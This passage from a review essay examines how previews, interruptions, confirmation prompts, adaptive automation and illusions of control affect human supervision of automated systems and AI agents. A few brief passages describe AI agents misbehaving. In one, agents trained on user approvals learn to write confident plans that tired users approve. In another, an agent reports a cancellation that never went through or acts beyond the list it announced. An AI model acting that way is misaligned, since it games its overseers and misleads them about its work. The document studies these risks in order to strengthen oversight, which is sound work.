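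Such an experiment would also have to account for actual control. If a supervisor can disconnect the autopilot, a message three seconds before the turn gives her three more seconds to do so. She then has more power to prevent a bad manoeuvre, so if she reports feeling more in control, her report is accurate. To study the feeling alone, an experimenter would have to disable the controls in both groups or let everyone intervene only from the same moment.

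### When the preview or the plan is wrong

In research on agency, a good preview is one that matches what happens next. That is not enough for supervision, because a system can do exactly what it announced and still be wrong. Three kinds of failure have quite different consequences:

| Failure | Example | Does the preview match what the supervisor sees? |
|---|---|---|
| The system departs from its announcement | It announces a right turn and turns left | No |
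| The system carries out a bad decision | It announces a right turn and turns right, into the path of another aircraft | Yes |
| The action fails but the display does not show it | It announces that a valve will close and displays it as closed, but the valve stays open | Yes |

A preview should help the supervisor notice when the system departs from what it announced. If it announced a right turn, a left turn surprises her. The mismatch should also weaken her feeling of control, which is useful here as a sign that something is wrong.

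The same mechanism operates when the system makes a bad decision, such as turning towards another aircraft. Her thought of the turn still comes before it and fits it, so Wegner's conditions are met as well as they would be for a good decision. She may therefore feel more in control of the turn than she would have without the message. The preview helps only if she compares the announced heading with the traffic, and the match between announcement and action doesn't prompt her to do that.

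The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how dangerous it can be when a system's action fails and nobody notices. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel indicated that it was closed. The light actually showed only that the system had ordered the valve to close. Partly because of this, the operators could not diagnose the problem for several hours, and the reactor core partly melted. The light was not a preview message like those in the experiments, but it also showed the action the system was meant to take. Operators need to be able to tell such a display from one that reports what has happened.

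AI agents that list their steps before carrying them out can fail in all three ways. An agent asked to cancel unused subscriptions might list five and cancel six, list one that its user still wants, or report a cancellation that never went through. The user can catch the second problem by reading the list beforehand, but she has to check her accounts afterwards to find the other two.

An experiment that averages over all faults could hide a harmful effect. As an invented example, suppose a system makes 10 errors by departing from its announcements and 10 by carrying out bad decisions. Without previews, supervisors catch 5 of each. With previews, they catch 9 of the departures but only 3 of the bad decisions, because those now seem to go according to plan. The total caught rises from 10 to 12, so the experimenters report that previews improve monitoring. But if the bad decisions are the ones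 that cause collisions, the previews have made the system more dangerous. Experimenters should therefore include both kinds of fault and report them separately.

### Whether people also accept more bad decisions

None of the experiments by Le Goff, Vantrepotte, Le Bars and Le Guillou reports separately how often people accepted good and bad decisions. The kitchen game comes closest to showing unwarranted trust. Teams scored lower when the cook did more of the work and higher when the human player did more, so on average players did better by acting themselves than by trying to coordinate. This correlation does not prove that leaving work to the cook lowered anyone's score. But players who saw the cook's intentions trusted it more, and its results evidently did not justify the extra trust.

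In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and collaborators studied people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not these were correct, and did not improve the joint decisions. Le Guillou and colleagues cite the study in support of their own finding. Designers of preview messages should worry about the same effect, although the explanations in this study accompanied advice and did not announce an action.

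Mercado and collaborators (2016) report more encouraging results, which Le Guillou and colleagues cite to support the idea that explanations can improve performance without drawbacks. In the experiment, a software agent recommended one of two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and people then chose between them. People chose better when the agent showed more of its reasoning and predicted outcomes. The agent sometimes recommended the worse plan, so people could not have gained much just by agreeing with it more often. They also trusted the agent more, and their workload did not increase.

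The two studies differ in many ways, so it isn't certain why one kind of explanation helped people judge the system's decisions while the other mainly led them to agree. One plausible reason is that people in the vehicle task could compare the system's plan with an alternative. A preview message that only says "turning right" doesn't allow this. Adding the heading the system rejected, and why, might improve monitoring, because a supervisor who knows something the system doesn't could see where its reasoning fails. A longer message takes longer to read, though, and supervisors may have the least time to read it when a decision most needs checking.

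## Interruptions that bring the operator back to the task

A supervisor can leave a preview message unread and carry on watching, or carry on daydreaming. An interruption is harder to ignore because it requires a response, even if only a glance or a click. Designers use four kinds, which differ in how much of the task they give back:

| Interruption | Example | What it can restore | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
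| Reminder to attend | "Keep eyes on road" | Attention | A small distraction, often repeated |
| Request for a decision | "Delete these files?" | Attention, a choice and actual control over one step | Time to understand the question and then to resume other work |
| Temporary return to manual control | Ten minutes of doing the automated task by hand | Actual control, practice and first-hand knowledge of the system's state | Higher workload for the whole period |
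| Takeover request | "Take the wheel now" | Actual control, if she is ready to use it | Catching up with the situation under time pressure |

Theories of agency suggest that these interruptions should also feel different. A reminder gives the supervisor no action to select and no movement to compare with its result, so the machine's next move should feel no more like her own. A request for a decision gives her something to select, provided she doesn't just click "yes" out of habit. Manual control brings back all the cues she had before automation, but she has to notice the machine's faults after it resumes the task, and the feeling of control may not last until then. A driver who takes over in an emergency controls what happens next, but she may well blame the car for causing the emergency.

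### Looking at the road and still crashing

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyses the responses of the 76 drivers in two of these experiments in more detail. The drivers sat in a Volvo that appeared to drive itself, although a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. For 30 minutes the Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then suddenly left the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and the driver had about three seconds to steer or brake.

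The researchers had told the drivers that the automation had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that drivers had to intervene when necessary. During the drive, a test leader watched each driver on video and triggered a dashboard message after long or repeated glances away from the road. If the driver ignored it, a stronger reminder followed, for example with a sound.

The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where the experiment required it, their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) crashed while looking at the object. Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel and received a reminder after taking them off for five seconds, whereas European rules then called for a warning after 15 seconds. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, this requirement did not affect how drivers responded.

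Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, and 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected it to act. They gave these answers after the event, and "I thought the car would stop" could also have been an excuse. But the answers fit what the drivers did, since some hit the object without ever touching the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers have to understand that they need to act, which looking at the road does not guarantee.

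Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis in which 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour. Drivers who were slow to respond to reminders were also at higher risk. A car could use slow responses as a sign that the driver needs something stronger than another reminder. Because all 76 drivers received reminders when they looked away, we can't tell from the results how many would have crashed without them.

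Some cars respond to inattention by handing control back to the driver. One driver quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* sometimes forgot to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or making a phone call, and the car beeped and then switched the automation off. Another found it hard to prove that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching the automation off. Drivers who miss a reminder can thus be asked to take over just when their inattention suggests they aren't ready to.

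Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, compared giving control to a distracted driver with taking it away. Their 31 participants drove a simulated car at a constant 70 km/h and had to change a CD six times. Under the "forced" policy, the car steered itself until an eye tracker registered that the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the driver had to steer. Under the "backup" policy, the driver steered and the automation took over when the driver looked away. The car's largest deviation from the centre of the lane was greater under the forced policy, and participants found that policy less acceptable.

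Participants were told to look at the CDs, so they could not keep the automation on by paying attention. The experiment shows what can go wrong when the car hands over to a distracted driver, but not whether the prospect of losing the automation would make drivers look away less. The simulator may also have exaggerated the errors, because at each handover the car's steering jumped to the angle of the physical wheel.

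### Ten minutes of manual control

A system can also return a task to the operator before anything has gone wrong. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people track a target and manage fuel in a flight simulation while they monitored an automated engine-status task, over three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everybody did the engine task by hand for ten minutes midway through the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly did so. For the comparison groups, the task stayed automated throughout.

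All groups detected few of the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes detected significantly more after the automation resumed.

This result is promising for the agency hypothesis because these people improved at a time when they had no more actual control than the comparison groups. Perhaps they still felt involved. But they had also just spent ten minutes learning what normal and abnormal readings look like, and had had a break from watching. They may also have taken the return of the task as a hint that the automation needed checking, which could have made them readier to report faults without making them better at recognising them. Parasuraman and colleagues tested whether the remedy worked, but they didn't test which of these explanations was right.

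*Return to Manual Control After Monitoring Automated Systems* (Avril, Navarro and colleagues, 2020) used a similar set of tasks to compare 90 minutes of uninterrupted automation with automation broken up by two manual sessions. The experiment involved 80 students and four levels of reliability. The manual sessions affected how long students looked at the automated task. Students also looked longer at automation with 0 per cent reliability than at automation with 100 per cent, whether or not they had manual sessions. However, the crashes on the Volvo test track suggest that looking time is a poor substitute for counting detected faults.

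Returning a task to the operator at intervals is one form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes as the work goes on. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of such systems and found that safety improved by about 0.30 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.05 to 0.55) and workload fell by about 0.50. The safety measure combines the detection of critical events with situation awareness and recovery from failures, and many of the systems also adapted by taking work away from busy operators. Designers therefore cannot use the average to estimate how much a period of manual control would improve monitoring.

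Johnson's comparison of triggers is more relevant to timing. Systems that changed the division of work in response to the operator's state, such as workload, had the largest benefits, followed by those that responded to events. Those that responded to poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and operators sometimes experienced the change as a correction. Yet in the 1996 experiment, returning the task only to poor monitors also worked, possibly because this gave them a task rather than taking one away, as happens when the machine steps in after an operator's mistake.

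The operator could also choose the moment of the handoff herself. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on several simultaneous tasks with automation that adapted to their estimated workload. Either the automation came on by itself or the aviator decided whether to switch it on. With voluntary handoffs, aviators understood the situation considerably better across transitions (η² = 0.58) and their reliance on the automation was better calibrated. Displays that explained the automation's state and reasons increased workload, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis, so an explanation at the moment of transition can hinder the operator.

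Vogl and colleagues varied how a task was handed to the machine, and consent may not work as well for handing it back to the operator. A bored supervisor who trusts the autopilot has little reason to ask for ten minutes of hand flying, even though she needs it most. A compromise would be to make the manual period compulsory but let her choose when it starts within, say, a quarter of an hour. Designers have little official guidance on such details. A review published by the US nuclear regulator found relatively few guidelines on how to divide tasks in adaptive systems or design their main features.

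### How long it takes to come back

Takeover requests depend on the person being able to return to the task when needed. In *Interrupted by my car?*, Janssen, Iqbal and colleagues (2019) argue that a driver who is handed control is handling an interruption, a process they divide into ten stages with different design problems. A driver who is reading an email, for example, has to notice the signal, stop reading, look at the road, work out what the other cars are doing and decide what to do before she can usefully turn the wheel. She may also glance back at the email to finish a sentence. Janssen and colleagues point out that people switch back and forth between tasks like this, so designers can't realistically expect an immediate and correct response.

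A quick response at one stage doesn't mean the handover has succeeded. A driver can grip the wheel within a second and still not know why she needs to. Pipkorn and colleagues timed several steps separately, including the first sign of surprise, putting hands on the wheel, steering and braking, and found that drivers who crashed were generally later at all of them.

Researchers distinguish the interruption lag, which is the time between an alert and the start of the interruption, from the resumption lag, which is the time a person needs after the interruption to get back to what she was doing. *Mitigating Supervisory-level Interruptions in Mission Control Operations* (Scott, Wan and colleagues, 2008) reports Altmann and Trafton's finding that people resumed faster if they could use the interruption lag to prepare.

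This is a reason to warn people in advance and to interrupt them between tasks. Someone who has just sent an email has little to remember, while someone halfway through a calculation has to keep her place in it or start again. For a supervisor, however, the moment has to suit both her own work and the machine's. A pause between emails may come while the car is entering a difficult junction. Waiting for a good moment also takes time, which is usually acceptable when the system needs approval for a purchase but not when it needs help avoiding a collision.

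When an interruption takes a supervisor away from a machine that keeps running, she has to find out what it did in her absence as well as remember where she was. Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had nine students supervise four simulated drones and called them into another room six times, for about two minutes each time. Some students had a timeline that marked events that had happened while they were away and let them view earlier states of the map. They noticed 90 per cent of these events, compared with 75 per cent for students without the timeline.

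The timeline made no significant overall difference to how quickly the students resumed the task (p = 0.63). Scott and colleagues report that it significantly improved simple decisions, but the p value of 0.102 is slightly above even the lenient threshold of 0.1 that they used. With nine students divided among three versions of the display, the experiment could have missed real effects and made chance differences look important.

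Their 2008 experiment was hardly more conclusive. Twelve participants each commanded a simulated team of drone operators and left for one minute at a time. Those with a timeline tended to make better decisions when they came back, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.24). Participants with military experience took about 25 seconds longer to respond if they had the timeline. Only two people clicked on it, so it is hard to attribute either difference to the tool. The change-detection tool that van der Kleij and colleagues tested was more clearly useful after interruptions.

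Participants without military experience took an average of 13.4 seconds to act after returning to the task. A car at 70 km/h travels about 260 metres in that time, while the object on the Volvo track reappeared only 60 metres ahead. Commanding drones and steering a car are too different to compare directly, but a designer who allows three seconds for a takeover is evidently assuming that the driver already knows what is going on.

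A level 3 automated car drives itself in certain conditions, and the driver must take over when prompted. *Examining Drivers' Sense of Agency When Operating Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a simulator study with 33 participants. It examined how transfers of control between car and driver affect drivers' sense of agency, how dangerous the situation seems to them, their trust, and whether they agree with the car's handoff decisions.

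Measuring agreement is also useful, because a driver may regain actual control and still resent the timing. If the car hands over just before a difficult merge, she has full control but may feel left to deal with the car's problem. However, none of these four measures assesses monitoring quality.

### AI agents that pause for confirmation

AI agents often stop to ask permission before they run a command, change a file or send a message. The request gives one choice back to the user, but she has to judge an action she did not plan, often while working on something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents as currently designed wear down the abilities this judgement requires.

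Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user wants the agent to finish her task but also has to guard against its mistakes, and it produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them. If it keeps asking for approval, she stops paying close attention to what she approves, which they call approval fatigue. She also does less of the work herself and loses the skill to recognise a bad step. They take the point about lost skill from Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that better automation leaves operators less prepared for the cases it can't handle.

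If developers count approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and train it accordingly, the agent may learn to write confident, simple plans that tired people approve. The user's attention then declines further, creating a feedback loop. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and approval doesn't match correctness.

The evidence is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and collaborators in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite developers' accounts of how dull it is to approve requests. They give no figure for how often people approve requests without checking, or how many errors get through as a result. Much of their evidence of declining skill comes from people who used AI to do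 a task, such as writing an essay, so it supports the claim that using AI weakens relevant abilities better than the claim that overseeing AI does. The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, and they call it "potential".

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This difference makes adaptation harder but doesn't rule it out. Only studies that follow the same users for months could settle whether people adapt.

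Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but reply that a tired user may not read an explanation or may trust it too readily. The timeline in the 2008 drone experiment is a small example of good information that went unused. The last objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on to produce them if the raters have stopped looking closely.

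Fewer, better-chosen requests are one of the remedies they propose. Suppose an agent makes *E* errors, a share *s* of which trigger a request, and the user recognises a share *h* of the errors she is asked about. Then

errors caught = *E* × *s* × *h*.

If the agent asks about everything, *s* is 1, but fatigue lowers *h*. In an invented example, a user who must approve 200 actions, 10 of them wrong, recognises 20 per cent of the errors and catches 2. If the agent asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, which include 7 of the errors, and she recognises 60 per cent of those, she catches 4.2 on average (10 × 0.7 × 0.6). She never sees the other three errors, so this works only if the rule for choosing requests reliably identifies risky actions. Designers would need to measure *h* at different rates of asking to find the best rate.

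Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes at once, so that the interruption falls at a task boundary and the user can see how related actions fit together. This suits document edits, which the user can undo, but not emails, which the agent has already sent by the time the user reviews the batch. For actions that can't be undone, they propose a gate, where the agent must wait for explicit verification and may have to offer alternatives instead of a single yes-or-no choice.

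Other proposals resemble the remedies for pilots. Users would regularly do the work without AI, take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks. Or the agent could ask users to record their own view before seeing its recommendation, which would show whether they had formed one. All of these measures take time, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

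A confirmation alone is little evidence that the user has checked the agent's work. Zhu and Cai (2026) make the same point about takeover buttons in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, noting that people can mistake the availability of a button for effective control. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether approval is meaningful by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user misses. An organisation could respond to missed errors with a break or retraining, but it would also need to count the user's false alarms, as with other supervisors. Planted errors would also provide enough faults to measure detection without making the agent itself less reliable, though users who know about them may check more carefully than usual.

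### Testing the timing of interruptions

None of the experiments described here varied the timing of interruptions and measured both felt agency and fault detection. The 1996 study comes closest for detection and the 2026 driving study for agency, but combining their results requires assuming that people feel similar agency during a handover and after a period of manual control. The evidence so far supports trying periodic manual control to improve monitoring, but it doesn't support choosing a schedule based on how much agency people feel.

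A better test could build on the ten-minute manual period. One group would do the task by hand in one ten-minute period, and another in ten one-minute periods. A third would watch a recording of someone else doing the task, which would provide much of the same information without any control. After the automation resumed, all three groups would rate their sense of agency at intervals and look for the same planted faults.

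If feeling in control keeps people alert, they should miss more faults as the feeling fades, and the group that only watched should do worse than the others. If that group did just as well, manual control would probably help because people learn from seeing the task done. Short spells of manual control might sustain the feeling better, but they would require ten handovers instead of one, each with its own resumption lag. The experimenter would also have to count the faults people missed during these handovers.

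## Real control and the mere feeling of it

A driver who takes the wheel after a takeover request regains actual control at once, but she may still feel that the car is running events. A person can also feel in control of something she can't influence. Both kinds of control are matters of degree, but dividing each into high and low gives four combinations:

| Felt control | Actual control | Example | Failure it invites |
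|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | A forecaster who can change any figure an algorithm produces | She overrules good forecasts |
| High | Low | A person who presses a brake key while the computer does the braking | She counts on a power she doesn't have |
| Low | High | A pilot who can disconnect the autopilot but doesn't think of the flight as her doing | She intervenes too late or not at all |
| Low | Low | A passenger in a driverless car without a stop button | Nobody corrects a fault, if the car's maker was counting on her to do so |

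A remedy that raises only felt control would make a pilot's impression more accurate, because she can change what the aircraft does, but it would give a passenger a false impression. Designers therefore need to know how much real control a person has before they try to make her feel more in control.

Even the forecaster, who has real control and feels in control, may oversee the system poorly. She can change a forecast, but she also has to know which forecasts are wrong.

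### Leaving people a small share of the decision

Designers can give people control over some parts of an action and not others. Zanatto, Bifani and Noyes (2023) varied whether the machine dictated what people did, when they did it, or whether they acted at all. An AI agent that asks for approval lets its user decide whether it acts, but the agent has already chosen what to do.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested how much control people need over an algorithm's results before they will use it. Their earlier work had shown that people often abandon a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own.

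In the first experiment, 288 people forecast how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants learned that it was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Three groups had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, but they differed in what they could do with the model's forecasts:

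| Permitted changes | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Any forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Up to 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |

The second experiment, with 816 people online, reduced how much participants could change the model's output. When they could not change it at all, 47 per cent chose to use the model. When they could change it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 per cent did, with no significant difference between these three groups. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it.

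Adjusting forecasts by two percentiles gives people very little control over a model that is wrong by 17.5 on average. If every adjustment went in the right direction, the average error would fall to 15.5 at best. The bonus changed only with every five percentiles of error, so at the model's average error, even perfect adjustments would not have increased it.

People may have chosen the adjustable model because it made them feel in control, or because they expected to correct its worst mistakes. The researchers measured people's choices, satisfaction and confidence but not their sense of agency, so the results don't distinguish between these reasons.

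A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the effect persists with experience. Participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method, learned how far off they had been and then chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round were more satisfied than those who had to accept them, and people limited to adjustments of 10 percentiles were no less satisfied than people who could adjust freely. Those who could adjust were also more willing to use the model's forecasts unchanged in the second round (30 against 12 per cent). However, people who had to accept the model's forecasts in the first round made none of their own, so they never saw how inaccurate their own would have been.

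The average errors in the second round were as follows:

| Method chosen | Average error |
|---|---|
| Model with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Model alone | 18.2 |
| Model with unlimited adjustments | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

People's small adjustments made no significant difference to the model's accuracy (p = 0.33), so this result does not show that they corrected its mistakes. The benefit came from getting people to use the model at all. This gain in acceptance was justified because the model performed better than they did.

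The same researchers found the basic result again in further experiments, including one with a different forecasting task. Another experiment showed that the effect isn't specific to machines. When people could adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share choosing an algorithm rose from 46 to 69 per cent, and the share choosing another person's forecasts rose from 21 to 41 per cent. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, by Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, repeated the original study and also examined a different kind of influence, in which people help shape the algorithm's input instead of changing its output.

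A tight limit on adjustments suits a model that is usually a bit wrong, but it keeps people from fully correcting an occasional large error. Suppose a clerical mistake leads the model to place a student at the 40th percentile, when her teacher knows she belongs near the 80th. With a limit of 2 percentiles, the teacher can raise the forecast only to 42. A teacher who can overrule half of the forecasts by any amount can correct it completely. In the first experiment, people accepted this freedom about as readily as small adjustments to every forecast, so designers may be able to let people fix serious errors without losing much acceptance.

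### Gentle and abrupt corrections

A machine can also leave the person in charge and correct only her dangerous actions, as a system called a safety filter does. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared two safety filters in a realistic car racing simulator. Both filters used the same estimate of safety, *h*, which falls to zero when the car is about to lose its last chance to avoid a crash or stay on the track.

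The abrupt filter did nothing until *h* reached zero and then replaced the driver's steering and pedal commands with its own. The smooth filter intervened earlier but stayed as close as it could to what the driver was doing. In the standard form of this method, the filter chooses the command that minimises

‖driver's command − applied command‖²

subject to the condition

*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × *h*(present state).

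The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly safety may decline. If α is 0.1 and *h* is 10, then *h* must be at least 9 a moment later. If *h* is 1, it must be at least 0.9, so the permitted decline shrinks as the car gets closer to danger. The driver notices gradual pressure instead of a sudden override. Oh and colleagues built a version that learns from experience in the simulator and needs no equations for how the car moves.

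The 83 volunteers drove for five minutes without help, then for ten minutes with the smooth filter, the abrupt filter or no filter, and then for five more minutes without help. They knew only that an AI might assist them in the middle session. The smooth filter intervened more of the time (30.3 per cent, against 19.7 per cent for the abrupt one) but changed the drivers' commands less (0.184 on average, against 0.305, on the researchers' scale). Drivers with the smooth filter felt significantly more in control.

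Whether drivers also had more actual control depends on how control is measured. The abrupt filter left them completely free for more of the session, while the smooth filter gave them more influence over the car during a correction. Their ratings followed the size of the corrections more than their frequency. This supports the idea that people feel in control when a machine helps with what they are trying to do.

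The smooth filter also made drivers safer. They had significantly fewer failures than drivers without a filter, and the two filters did not differ significantly in safety. Oh and colleagues conclude that the smooth filter does not compromise agency. This conclusion is a little too strong, because unassisted drivers still reported the most control on average, and with 25 to 29 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest loss of agency.

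For human oversight, the main limitation is that the filter monitored the driver, and nobody had to notice when the filter itself was wrong. A faulty correction might even be harder to detect as a gentle nudge than as a sideways jerk of the car. Oh and colleagues also warn that after long use, drivers could come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skills.

### Feeling in control of something the computer stops

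The racing drivers kept real influence over the car, but people can feel in control without much influence. In Wen and colleagues' dot game, the feeling of control rose even though the computer ignored wrong commands. In the tracking task, it fell only above about 90 per cent automation, and Ueda and colleagues recommend letting operators keep using the controls to preserve it.

Nakashima and Kumada (2022), in *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, increased people's feeling of control even over something they did not control. In their first experiment, 24 volunteers watched a black circle move across a screen and pressed a key to brake it near a goal. In 90 of every 105 trials, the computer stopped the circle near the goal regardless of when they pressed. The volunteers knew that some trials worked this way. In half of these 90 trials, the circle briefly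 flashed white when they pressed the key. After every trial, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they felt that they had stopped the circle themselves.

| Who braked, and what the circle did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Computer, no flash | 5.82 |
| Computer, flash at the key press | 6.08 |
| Participant, no flash | 6.80 |

The flash raised the rating by 0.26 points (p = 0.007), about a quarter of the difference between automatic and manual braking. In a separate block, flashes at random moments lowered it from 5.91 to 5.54. To raise the rating, the circle therefore had to respond to the key press rather than just attract attention.

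In a second experiment with 24 other people, Nakashima and Kumada compared a flash of the circle with a white square that appeared above it. The flash raised ratings from 5.07 to 5.51, but the square had no significant effect. In a third experiment, people always did the braking themselves, and the flash made no difference, even when a long delay made them feel much less in control. Nakashima and Kumada suggest that the flash makes people less inclined to credit the system with the outcome, which would matter only if they think the system might be responsible.

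The ratings were surprisingly high even without a flash, given that the computer had done all the braking. Participants could not be certain which trials were automatic, so they may have been rating how likely it was that they had stopped the circle. If so, the flash misled them, even though the circle never flashed when they did the braking themselves. Anyone who noticed this could have taken the flash as proof that the computer was in control.

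Nakashima and Kumada also report that people who lost more of their feeling of control to automation gained more from the flash (r = 0.43). This result is less informative than it looks, because chance variation alone would produce some positive correlation. They calculated both the loss and the gain by subtracting the same rating, the one for automatic trials without a flash, so someone who happened to give low ratings in those trials would seem to lose a lot from automation and gain a lot from the flash.

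The researchers acknowledge that the effect has little direct use for supervisors, because a person who only watches presses no key for the machine to respond to. They didn't test whether the stronger feeling improved attention or the ability to take over.

### The case for useful illusions

Psychologists knew long before these experiments that people could feel in control of chance events. In Ellen Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975), office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Those who had picked their own ticket later wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who had been given one without choosing wanted $1.96. Choosing did not affect their chances of winning. Langer argued that people become more confident than they should be when a chance situation has features of a skilled task, such as choice, competition or practice. Giving the supervisor of an automated system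 a key to press adds such a feature, whether or not the key does anything.

Some researchers see a use for an illusory feeling of control. Nakashima and Kumada (2020), in *Explicit Sense of Agency in an Automatic Control Situation*, think it is important to maintain the sense of agency during automatic control, if necessary "illusorily". Pagliari and colleagues say illusions of control are common when people work with machines. They accept that creating them on purpose raises ethical questions, but want to weigh these against the benefits, mainly that the operator stays engaged.

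Under the agency hypothesis, operators neglect a task because they feel no part in it. If so, a harmless response to their actions could keep them engaged and ready to take over, while the automation keeps doing the work just as precisely.

The experiments on monitoring have not established the argument's weakest step, that feeling in control makes an operator readier to act. The argument also works only if the operator has some real power in reserve. A passenger without brakes gains nothing from staying alert to a crash she can't prevent, but a pilot who can disconnect the autopilot does gain something. A designer could strengthen the pilot's feeling of control honestly, by showing her what she can still change and when. An illusion is worth considering only where the operator has real power and the illusion keeps her attentive when honest methods fail, and nobody has yet demonstrated such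 a case.

### Deception and misplaced confidence

Nakashima and Kumada raise the objection that designers would be deceiving the people who depend on their system. Designers could perhaps disclose the trick without losing its effect, since the flash raised participants' ratings in the experiment even though they knew that the computer often did the braking. But knowing that a system is sometimes automatic is different from knowing that its designers added a signal to make users feel responsible for what it does. An operator who learned the signal's purpose might reasonably begin to doubt the other displays as well.

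An illusion of control can also teach people the wrong lesson. Suppose a car brakes automatically at junctions, and the driver presses the pedal each time without affecting the braking. If the car always stops in time, she learns that pressing the pedal 20 metres before the line is early enough. When the automatic braking fails, she presses it at 20 metres, but the car needs 35 to stop. Pressing the pedal kept her active but misled her about the brakes. A driver who felt no control might have known that she lacked practice.

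Nakashima and Kumada similarly warn that people who feel in control when they aren't may behave carelessly and cause accidents. Their experiment didn't test this, and feeling in control could also make some people more careful. Researchers could test the effect by turning off the automatic braking without warning and measuring how soon people with and without the illusion of control start to brake.

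### Blame without power

Feeling in control can also lead a person to accept blame for something she could not change. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the wider problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where the operators misled by the valve light received much of the blame.

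Other people may hold an operator responsible just because of her job title, even if she doesn't feel in control. If she has an illusion of control, she may also hold herself responsible. In the ghost game, most people denied causing a movement that the computer had chosen. That judgement was fairly accurate, but a display designed to make the computer's choice feel like the person's own could weaken it.

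An organisation can be under an illusion of control too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for oversight arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. A hospital might tell patients that a doctor checks every AI diagnosis, while giving her so many cases that she can't. She may know she has no real control, while the patients and managers who rely on her believe she does. Making her feel more in control would not correct their mistake.

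### What effective oversight requires

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four conditions for effective human oversight set out by Sterz and collaborators (2024). An overseer needs the means to intervene (causal power) and enough knowledge to recognise and reduce risks (epistemic access). She must also be in control of her own conduct, for example not exhausted or drunk (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

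The condition of fitting intentions comes closest to the agency hypothesis, because a person who feels that her work makes no difference may stop caring about it. Faas and colleagues argue that interfaces should therefore support engagement, meaning and a sense of agency as well as accurate monitoring. But a person can want to do the job properly without feeling in control. A night nurse may feel no agency over an automatic infusion pump and still watch it carefully because she cares about the patient.

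Gaube and colleagues define oversight by its purpose of reducing risk, and judge its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding tasks: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors and deciding whether to override them, and working with it so well that person and system perform better together than either would alone. A supervisor could feel equally in control during all three, although detecting an error takes different knowledge from taking over after an alarm.

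Article 14 of the EU AI Act turns some of these requirements into legal duties. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated output). They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system safely.

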